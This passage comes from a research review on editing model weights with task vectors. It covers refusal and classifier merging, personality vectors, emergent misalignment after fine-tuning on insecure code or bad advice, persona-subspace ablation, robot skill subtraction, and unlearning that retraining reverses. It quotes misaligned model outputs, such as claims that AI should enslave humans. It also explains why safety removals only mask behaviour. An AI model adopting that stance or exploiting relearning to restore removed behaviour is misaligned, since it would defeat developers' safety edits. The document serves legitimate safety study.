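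Guessing among four labels would give about 25% accuracy, yet the base model got 0.3%, so most of its answers were probably not usable labels. A merged model might still recognise harm but be marked wrong because it responds with a refusal or ordinary prose. The classifier probably refused so few attacks because it answered them with labels. One model should answer a harmful prompt with a label and the other with a refusal, and a single answer can't easily be both. Weight disentanglement can't hold for two vectors that both change the output on the same inputs, so the failure is less surprising than the near-right angle between them suggests.

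Choudhary and colleagues also looked for separate parts inside the two models by searching for the smallest set of attention heads (units that bring in information from other words) that each model needed for its task. The classifier needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refuser needed 63, with 46 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would also share 46 on average, so the overlap is not evidence for either separate or shared compartments. After the linear merge, 82% of the heads that only the refuser had needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the classifier had needed. Matching the amount of data largely removed this difference, but classification still failed.

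These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector is an independent part that keeps working when combined with any other. Refusal was robust, since half its vector preserved most of the behaviour. This may simply be because a model can refuse almost any request in the same few words, whereas grading harm requires different answers to similar prompts.

### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, built task vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues each, with one copy for a high level and one for a low level of each trait. They then subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's weights to get its personality vector. To measure the traits, they turned a standard 44-item questionnaire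 into an interview and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

Scaling a single vector gave fine control over its trait. Across coefficients from 0.1 to 2, the trait score correlated with the coefficient at above 0.9, and agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. The effect kept growing past a coefficient of 1. With the low-agreeableness vector added at a coefficient of 2, the model wrote, "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game." Performance on an instruction-following test stayed stable, so the edit did not work simply by damaging the model.

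Local linearity also predicts smooth scaling, but the transfer experiments provide stronger evidence of separability. Sun and colleagues added the vectors to models already specialised by other training, which is the third test for a separable objective. The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean version of Llama and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one. The low-extraversion vector had little effect, lowering the scores only to 3.00 and 2.13. The training dialogues were in English, so the vectors must contain more than English phrases.

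The vectors also changed the character of role-playing models. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a model that played Beethoven raised its extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When the interviewer asked whether it was sometimes shy, the original model described a shy and isolated childhood, while the edited model denied being shy and called itself a genius. The change in manner is consistent across different models, all built from the same Llama base, but it is less clear that the models would make different choices. In the Korean and role-playing experiments, Sun and colleagues also reduced the specialised model's own task vector to 0.6 of its full strength and increased the personality vector to 1.4, so they did not simply add the two vectors at full strength.

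Combining all five traits was less successful. Sun and colleagues made models with every combination of high and low traits, using coefficients of 0.1 to 0.4 because larger totals harmed instruction-following. With plain task arithmetic, the average correlation between the intended and measured traits was 0.58. Adding DARE raised it to 0.65, while describing the desired personality in the prompt gave 0.83. Part of the fall from 0.9 may reflect the narrower range of coefficients. They found that the ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, and suggest that this overlap caused interference.

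This overlap is revealing because the ten vectors include opposite traits. If the high and low vectors for a trait are equally long, we can write them as

τ_high = c + t and τ_low = c − t

where c is what they share, t is what distinguishes them, and c and t are at right angles. Their cosine is then

(‖c‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖²)

A vector that contained only the trait would have a cosine of −1 with the vector for the opposite trait. A cosine of 0.3 means the part the two vectors share makes up 65% of each vector's squared length. That part could include anything the dialogue datasets have in common, such as talking like a person with feelings.

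The subtraction experiments show what this shared part does. The table gives each trait's score after subtracting its high or low vector from the base model.

| Trait | Base model | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
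| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but all five scores ended below the base model's. On average, subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score by 1.44 points, and subtracting a low-trait vector lowered it by 0.55. If the effects of the shared part (c) and the trait part (t) simply add, removing the shared part lowered scores by about 1.0 point on average, and the trait part moved them up or down by only 0.45, in the expected direction for all five traits. Most of the average effect of subtraction therefore did not depend on which end of the trait the vector came from.

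The edited models also began to answer interview questions with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that subtraction had weakened general conversational ability. Half the difference between the high and low vectors would equal t, because c cancels, so using it would test more cleanly whether a trait can be reversed. Even then, a questionnaire about a model's character measures how the model describes itself more than what it pursues.

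### Misalignment that spreads from a narrow dataset

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

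If different harmful datasets cause misaligned answers on unrelated subjects by strengthening the same thing in a model, merging models trained on two of those datasets should preserve the behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested this with public LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some were trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice, and both kinds gave such answers.

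Across the tested mixtures, the merged models kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment that a simple interpolation between the parents would predict. In an equal mixture, the figures were 95% for Qwen and 92% for Llama. But mixing a misaligned model equally with one fine-tuned on a harmless task removed almost all the broad misalignment. One would expect this if the misaligned task vectors share a part that averaging preserves.

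However, the vectors need not share a direction in weight space, because perpendicular weight changes can have overlapping effects on behaviour, as they did in Hamidieh and colleagues' models. Direct evidence of shared directions has to come from the weights themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites such evidence from Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that training on different harmful datasets changes the weights in overlapping low-rank subspaces.

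The sudden loss of misalignment when a misaligned model is mixed with a harmless one is also easier to explain on a logarithmic scale. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01% to 25%. Halving the change in log-odds gives a probability of about 0.6%, so halving the task vector could remove nearly all the visible behaviour even if the network's internal response were linear.

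Zhou and Rodolà found that the broad behaviour usually faded before the narrow one. In the medical version of Qwen, with 40% of the weight on the harmless model, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the misalignment on medical questions. Broad misalignment also faded first when they randomly deleted entries from the task vector without merging anything. They conclude that the network encodes the narrow behaviour more redundantly. But harmful medical answers might also have been somewhat more likely than broadly misaligned ones in the original model, even if too rare to appear in a sample, in which case equal reductions in log-odds would leave more of them. Either way, a developer who checked the merged model only for broad misalignment could miss the remaining narrow harm.

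In Nadaf's experiments, the effects of task vectors clearly did not add. Nadaf trained four LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each on bad data from a different subject, then added their task vectors and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a fixed set of misaligned replies. The combined vector raised the average log-probability of those replies by 115.6, but three of the four vectors each raised it by more on their own. If the effects had added, the increase would have equaled the sum of the four individual increases. Training on all four subjects together raised it by 128.2.

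But training on harmless data of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2, so most of this increase did not come from harmful content. On a measure that also subtracted the log-probability of good replies, joint training did worse than adding the vectors. Addition clearly fails, but these figures are weak evidence that training on several subjects makes a model more disposed to misalignment.

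### Removing a persona from activations and from weights

Nadaf's main experiment tests whether broad misalignment depends on a representation that exists before harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf generated ordinary replies with the original Qwen model, then fed each reply back to it twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as careful. Because the replies were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and used the main directions of difference to define a persona subspace with at most four dimensions per layer, out of 5,120.

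Nadaf removed this persona subspace from the activations at three layers every time the network ran during fine-tuning on bad financial advice, but not during testing. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0% of answers, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. In a separate experiment, Nadaf filtered the weight gradients so that training could not write directly along the persona subspace. This had almost no effect, with broad misalignment at 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

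The two interventions are not equivalent. In a simplified layer, the activations change from x to

x + W F(x)

where F(x) is what the layer computes and W is the matrix that writes the result back. Removing a subspace from the activations removes it from the whole sum, including whatever earlier layers put into x. Filtering the update to W only prevents that update from adding more along the subspace. Training can still write in another direction, which a later layer converts into the persona direction. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes the more general point that fine-tuning W and steering activations can produce different functions, because steering acts on x and the layer's contribution together.

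The activation experiment also trained LoRA corrections to seven kinds of weight matrix, while the gradient experiment trained only the two kinds that write back to the activations, so Nadaf compares each intervention only with its own control. The contrast shows that blocking direct changes along an activation direction need not block the behaviour associated with it, but the weights may still help store the disposition. When Nadaf instead allowed the weights to change only along the persona subspace, 11.5% of answers were still broadly misaligned.

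Preventing misalignment in the activation experiment also eliminated the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach. The share of reckless, in-character answers on the training subject fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf had planned to count the edit as precise only if this share changed by no more than five percentage points. We can't tell from this result whether the edit removed a general disposition to cause harm or the ability to portray a bad character at all. The broad and narrow scores both come from ratings of how aligned the answers are, so anything that made all answers safer would lower both. With the gradient filter, both the narrow behaviour, at 81.9%, and the broad misalignment persisted.

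The random subspace is a weaker control than it appears, because the model probably used its dimensions much less than those of the persona subspace, even though the two had the same number. Nadaf did not remove an equally active subspace unrelated to personas. The persona subspace also overlapped considerably with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Removing only the part of the subspace at right angles to that direction still brought misalignment to zero, so general damage to the assistant character is a less likely explanation.

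Nadaf also tried to edit misaligned models after training. In the experiment closest to task arithmetic, Nadaf isolated the persona component of each published model's task vector and subtracted it from the model's weights. This component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and removing it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of three models. A related edit to the matrices that write into the activations also failed. After that edit, injecting the persona direction produced misalignment at the same strength as before, and when Nadaf extracted the persona representation again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

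These failures all involved one way of translating an activation direction into weights. Nadaf reports that the resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The actual task vectors were much more concentrated in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not test removing after training. A removable component might therefore exist elsewhere, but a researcher who finds a meaningful direction in activations still doesn't know which weights to subtract.

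*First-Order Steering* (2026) describes combining several steering vectors as a persistent difficulty and proposes deriving them from weight changes, which researchers can merge more accurately. A weight change ΔW shifts a layer's output by ΔW h, where h is the layer's input, so the shift varies from prompt to prompt, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector each time. A weight edit can therefore apply a disposition differently across situations, but its effect is harder to describe as movement along one direction.

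The training method also affects whether a task vector lies along a persona direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure or secure code, using either LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight. With LoRA, the component of the weight changes along the persona direction was 3.7 times as large as expected by chance for insecure code and 1.7 times for secure code. With ordinary fine-tuning, it was about 1.4 times as large for both. Broad misalignment was also higher with LoRA, at 3.4% compared with 0.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

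This doesn't mean ordinary fine-tuning is generally safer. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train a model on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were broadly misaligned. They suggest that LoRA's limited capacity makes it easier to strengthen an existing persona than to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. The same harmful dataset can produce task vectors with different contents. Subtracting a vector trained on insecure code might remove a broad disposition in one case and little more than a coding habit in another.

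### A shared disposition or shared habits of answering

Emergent misalignment looks like a disposition because it spreads across subjects. Three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, also seem to use some of the same components (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*). Three of 368 attention heads were among the five most important for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5%, and from 41.7% to 11.1%. Replacing random sets of heads had much less effect or none. The tests used only nine prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir caution that the direction they used to find the heads may also reflect the content or style of the answers.

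There is good evidence that output habits matter. Betley and colleagues trained a model on number sequences written by another model that had been told to be evil. The trained model was most misaligned when the test questions were structured like the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when the prompt required a code format. If a disposition governed behaviour regardless of format, these changes in format would not obviously matter so much.

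Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a prompt from the type of response it asks for. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples of advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation in medicine, finance or sports. Misalignment spread more to the same type of response on another subject than to a different type of response on the same subject. Advice and tutoring transferred well to each other, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The vector's scope here may be something like "how to give advice", which is broader than medical text but narrower than an aim that governs everything the model does.

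A change in style alone does not easily explain some other results. In the activations Nadaf studied, about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style, though that figure depends on the styles Nadaf chose, and the overlap was still well above chance. More directly, training on bad data from four subjects made 26.9% of answers misaligned, compared with 1.0% for equally varied harmless data. Something about the harmful content therefore mattered beyond the amount and variety of training.

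The role of intent is less certain. Betley and colleagues found that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training data gave a legitimate reason for writing insecure code. This suggests that their models learned something about the assistant's character from otherwise identical answers. Nadaf did not reproduce that difference in the behaviour of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational explanation. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first training gradient.

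Both explanations can be partly right. A model could represent a reckless writer, and fine-tuning could strengthen that representation mostly in situations that call for similar answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the activation changes that narrow fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This overlap fits a shared disposition, but it would also appear if the model had learned one new way of answering both kinds of prompt.

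One could distinguish these explanations by taking a misalignment vector trained on advice and subtracting it from a model that became misaligned through a very different task, such as operating software. The test would succeed if the edited model stopped choosing harmful actions, including those that involve no harmful prose, but could still describe or role-play a reckless character. Success would be much stronger evidence for a movable disposition than a drop in harmful answers to free-form questions. It might still not show that an objective had been removed, because Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and contrast it with goal misgeneralization, the failure seen in CoinRun.

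## Subtracting a skill from a robot policy, and retraining it

The evidence on dispositions comes mostly from what models write. Each action a robot takes changes what it sees next, so a small early error can lead to a situation that its training never covered. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, subtracted task vectors from networks that control a robot arm. They then used closed-loop evaluation, running the edited networks from start to finish in a simulator, both on the skill they wanted to remove and on those they wanted to keep.

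The networks are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which choose a robot arm's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In most designs, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller action head turns its output into movements. MergeVLA, the main policy in these experiments, has about 1.4 billion weights, including 0.16 billion in the action head.

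### Ten goals in one scene

The tasks come from LIBERO-Goal, one of several suites in *LIBERO*, a robotics benchmark by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023). The suite's ten tasks use the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in the goal, such as opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, putting a bowl on the stove or pushing a plate to the front of the stove. The simulator counts an attempt as successful if the objects end up in the required state.

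LIBERO-Goal comes closer than CLIP's image datasets to the problem of objectives that share inputs, because only the instruction identifies the robot's task. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without instructions. It succeeded in 9.8% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal, about the rate expected from choosing among the ten tasks at random, compared with 97.4% for a policy with instructions. On three other suites, where the scene is enough to identify the task, the policy without instructions succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time. LIBERO-Goal's tasks still have differently worded instructions, so weight disentanglement is possible in principle.

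The word "goal" can imply more than these policies are trained to do. They learn each LIBERO task by imitating 50 human demonstrations, so a network could copy the movements that open a drawer without representing an open drawer as an outcome to achieve.

For each task i, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an expert from a shared base model and subtracted its task vector, τ_i, from a policy trained on all ten tasks:

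θ_edit = θ_multitask − ατ_i

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors from the base model. Here, the policy being edited has already learned the behaviour, as a finished model with an unwanted objective would have.

### What each subtraction removed

Wang and colleagues subtracted each of the ten vectors separately, using a scaling coefficient of 1, and tested every edited policy 20 times on each of the ten tasks. The original policy succeeded at least 95% of the time on every task. They counted the target skill as suppressed if its success rate fell to 20% or below, and as separated from the other nine skills (the controls) if those still averaged at least 40% success.

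Five skills met both conditions. Their success rates fell to between 0% and 15%, while the controls kept 58% of their original success on average. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the plate, or the one for putting the wine bottle on the rack, reduced success on every skill to 0%. The other three skills remained after their own vectors were subtracted. Success at putting the bowl on top of the cabinet fell only to 30%, and success at putting the bowl on the stove and at turning on the stove stayed at 100%.

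The skills that resisted subtraction are hard to reconcile with the view that skills are separate parts of the weights. After Wang and colleagues subtracted the vector for turning on the stove, the policy still turned on the stove every time, but the other nine skills kept only 37% of their original success. If the vector had contained that skill as a separate part, we would expect subtracting it to remove the skill and leave the other nine largely intact.

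Which skills resist subtraction also depends on the model. In π0.5, a larger policy with 3 billion weights, subtraction completely suppressed both of the stove skills that had stayed at 100% in MergeVLA. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the plate had disabled MergeVLA altogether, but it left three control skills in π0.5 with an average success rate of 68%. In OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion weights, subtraction suppressed all three skills that had been reliable enough to test. The controls averaged 51%, down from 60% before the edits, although most of these figures come from only ten attempts each.

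For MergeVLA's five separated skills, Wang and colleagues then chose the smallest coefficient that had reduced the target skill's success rate to 0% and repeated the test from 20 new starting states.

| Subtracted skill | Coefficient | Target success | Original control success kept, on average | Success on worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
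| Put the bowl in the top drawer | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the stove | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Suppression held up in every case, although 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. The controls kept 52% of their original success on average, but they can fail abruptly. With the cream cheese task subtracted at a coefficient of 1, the policy still succeeded at that task 15% of the time and kept 64% of its success on the controls. Increasing the coefficient to 1.25 eliminated the remaining successes, but also nearly all success on the controls.

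The damage doesn't follow an obvious pattern. After the middle-drawer edit, the policy put the bowl in the top drawer in 7 of 20 attempts, down from 17, perhaps because both tasks involve opening a drawer. But it also put the wine bottle on the rack in only 8 attempts, down from 19, and didn't get worse at putting the bowl on the plate.

A policy retrained on the nine other tasks never opened the middle drawer and averaged 95.6% on the controls, compared with 73.9% after subtraction. A network can therefore have the nine skills without the tenth, but subtracting the task vector doesn't produce that network. Gradient-Difference, which raises the loss on the unwanted task while keeping it low on the others, reached 88.3% on the controls. Retraining and Gradient-Difference both need training data at the time of removal, whereas subtraction needs only the finished vector.

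### Random vectors and reversed signs

A random vector of the same length reduced success at opening the middle drawer only from 100% to 75%, so the direction of the task vector matters. But the task vector also harmed some of the control skills more than the random vector did, which counts against the idea that it is specific to its task. At a coefficient of 1, subtracting the drawer vector reduced success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet to 15% and at putting the bowl in the top drawer to 0%, while the random vector left these skills at 85% and 40%. In Ilharco and colleagues' largest CLIP model, by contrast, the two kinds of vector damaged the control task equally.

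A likely reason is that each expert had to learn more than its own task. The shared base model couldn't open the drawer and probably couldn't do the other nine tasks either. The drawer vector must then include much of the ability to control this arm in this scene, and subtracting it would affect every skill that relies on that ability.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far subtracting a small amount of a skill's vector shifted the vision-language model's final activations. They divided the shift on that skill's inputs by the average shift on the other skills' inputs. This ratio should be far above 1 if the vectors are well disentangled, but it ranged from 0.86 to 1.21 across the ten skills. These shifts don't always change the robot's movements, but the vectors evidently affect activations on other skills' inputs too.

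Subtracting the drawer vector reduced success at opening drawers to 0%, while adding it to the finished policy left success at 50%. The sign of the edit matters, but adding a self-contained drawer-opening part shouldn't halve a policy's success at opening drawers. A better explanation is that a change this large moves the network away from weights that work, and does so faster in one direction than the other. Success at the control task, putting the bowl on the stove, stayed at 90% or above with either edit. The random vector didn't disrupt that task either, so the task is a lenient test of side effects.

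The results also depend on details of training. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer expert three times, varying only the order of the data. Subtracting each of the three resulting vectors at a coefficient of 1 left the success rate for opening the drawer at 0%, 70% and 5%. A vector from an expert trained with a LoRA rank of 16 instead of 64 left it at 95%. The full ten-task results come from a single training seed, so the pattern across skills might differ with another seed.

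### Several skills at once, and other suites

Subtracting more than one skill at a time failed. Wang and colleagues divided the sum of k task vectors by √k, which keeps the edit about as long as a single vector when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. With two vectors, the success rate on both target skills fell to 0%, but the remaining skills averaged only 10%. With three or more, the policy could do nothing. Making the vectors perpendicular before subtracting them didn't help.

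Combining skills by addition also failed. Adding the drawer vector to the base model produced a policy that opened the drawer 95% of the time, but adding the average of that vector and the vector for putting the bowl on the stove produced a policy that could do neither task. Averaging halves each vector, which may explain part of this failure, but adding four full-strength vectors to a finished policy also disabled every tested skill in both OpenVLA and π0.5. These results count against both readings of task arithmetic, separable parts and a nearly linear response to vectors of this length, because under either one the vectors should combine.

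Testing on recorded data would have missed some of this. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues either subtracted the drawer vector from MergeVLA's weights or added two vectors to them. Addition raised the loss on demonstrations by less than subtraction did (0.05 versus 0.09), but the policy then never succeeded at a control skill, compared with 90% of the time after subtraction. A policy that predicts each recorded movement fairly well can still fail when it controls the robot and its own mistakes affect its later inputs.

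The separation between target and controls also disappeared in the other three suites, where Wang and colleagues tested four skills each. In the Object suite, where the robot puts different objects in a basket, three of the four targets fell to 10% or below, but the controls averaged only 5.8%. In the Long-horizon suite, where tasks have several steps, two targets were suppressed and the controls averaged 11.7%. In the Spatial suite, where the robot must pick the right bowl by its location, only one target was fully suppressed, and all three of its controls were suppressed too.

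The angles between task vectors don't explain these differences. The average cosine between the vectors for the vision-language model was 0.013 to 0.014 in all four suites. Within LIBERO-Goal, the cosine between two vectors was unrelated to how much subtracting one harmed the other's skill (rank correlation −0.03). Wang and colleagues hypothesize that tasks in the other suites share more of their movements. LIBERO-Goal is also the only suite where the instruction determines what the robot should do.

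### A goal, a routine or a link to the instruction

The edited policy might have lost the goal of having the drawer open, the movements that open it, or the link from the instruction to those movements. Success rates can't distinguish these possibilities, because an arm that stays still, one that misses the handle and one that turns on the stove instead all score zero.

Editing the parts of the network separately suggests that the movements themselves survived. In MergeVLA, subtracting only the vision-language model's share of the drawer vector still reduced drawer-opening to 0%, but it did less damage to other skills (three controls averaged 70%, compared with 38% after the full edit). Subtracting only the action head's share left drawer-opening at 80%. In π0.5, success on the target skill was 0% after the edit to the vision-language model and 100% after the edit to the action head. The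 comparison in MergeVLA is uneven, though. The vision-language model accounts for about 97% of the task vector's squared length, so the edit to the action head was much smaller.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar division, found by editing activations. The results suggest that the vision-language model selects the task and the action part generates the movement. In four of five kinds of policy, editing the vision-language side restored the choice of task when the robot had no instruction.

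But the policy may be selecting something much cruder than a goal. Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5's action part during one task and inserted them during another. In simulation, the arm followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. They repeated this with a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, whereas without the inserted activations it went to the new one. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) likewise finds that an instruction can send π0.5's gripper to where the named object stood during training. An instruction seems to work at least partly as a cue for a learned movement to a particular place.

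Wang and colleagues also reworded the drawer instruction in three ways. The original policy succeeded 80% to 95% of the time with the new wordings, and the edited policy never succeeded. The edit therefore affected more than the response to one phrase, but it could still have broken only the link between requests to open the drawer and the movements that open it.

A broken link between instruction and action fits the evidence better than a lost goal or a lost routine. The edit works through the part of the network that processes the instruction, and it spares other skills best in the suite where the instruction matters most. However, each expert was fine-tuned on only one task, so it could have learned to open the drawer regardless of the instruction. Its vector might then contain a general tendency to move towards the drawer in this scene, and subtracting the vector would discourage that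 movement under every instruction.

One could test this by checking what the edited robot does instead. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives robot policies the wrong instruction for a scene, then checks the final state against every task in the suite to see which one the robot completed. If an edited policy responded to the drawer instruction by competently doing something else, it would have kept its general skill but lost the ability to choose the right task. Showing that it had lost a goal would also require testing it in situations where opening the drawer takes different movements from those in the demonstrations.

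### Masking and removal

Subtracting a skill from a network might remove what the skill depends on, or it might only mask the skill, leaving it in the weights but keeping the network from using it. Retraining can help distinguish the two. If the skill is gone, relearning it should take about as long as teaching it to a similar network that never had it, whereas a masked skill should return quickly.

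Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of MergeVLA on the middle-drawer task and measured their success along the way.

| Training steps | Base model | Drawer vector subtracted | Original multitask policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 95% | 95% |

After 250 training steps, the edited policy had recovered most of the skill, while the base model, which had never learned it, still failed every time. Wang and colleagues describe this as consistent with masking but caution that the result comes from one skill and one training seed.

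The edited policy also had an advantage unrelated to the drawer skill, because it could still do many of the other tasks. The base model was the starting point for all the experts, so it apparently had to learn to control the arm in this scene as well as to open the drawer. A policy that had truly lost the drawer skill, but no others, might have recovered just as fast as the edited one. The policy that Wang and colleagues retrained on the nine other tasks would be a fairer comparison, but their relearning test doesn't include it. The edited policy's advantage was also brief, since the base model caught up by step 500.

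Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made the fairer comparison with small language models. They trained one model on English and Korean text and a second, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, with the same command of English and the same apparent ignorance of Korean. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

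This is strong evidence that an ability can remain in the weights even when the model's ordinary outputs show no sign of it. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the oracle, and it relearned Korean at about the oracle's speed, so imitation had copied the behaviour without the hidden ability. The same approach made ordinary unlearning methods much more robust, but training a new network takes a lot of computation. A version that needs less partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights, then trains it to behave as it did before the scrambling. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

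Brief retraining can also undo unlearning in larger models. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, and reduced its accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 78.9% to 0%. Altered prompts, jailbreaks and examples in the prompt failed to bring the knowledge back, much as rewording failed to bring back drawer-opening, but brief retraining restored accuracy to 78.2%. These experiments used other unlearning methods rather than task-vector subtraction, though gradient ascent is closely related to it.

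Newer methods reduce the problem but don't solve it. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than several standard ones but still falls short of retraining without the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports almost complete forgetting on a test with fictional facts, but fine-tuning its models on those facts for one epoch also weakens the forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods are vulnerable because they mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Its own method targets minor components, which recover less. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) compares unlearned and retrained models along straight lines between their weights. Its results suggest that most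 approximate unlearning methods produce models that work by a different mechanism from retrained ones.

A masked behaviour can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, describes studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after fine-tuning on related but harmless data. A developer who subtracts an unwanted behaviour, confirms it is gone and then fine-tunes the model for another purpose would therefore need to test for it again.
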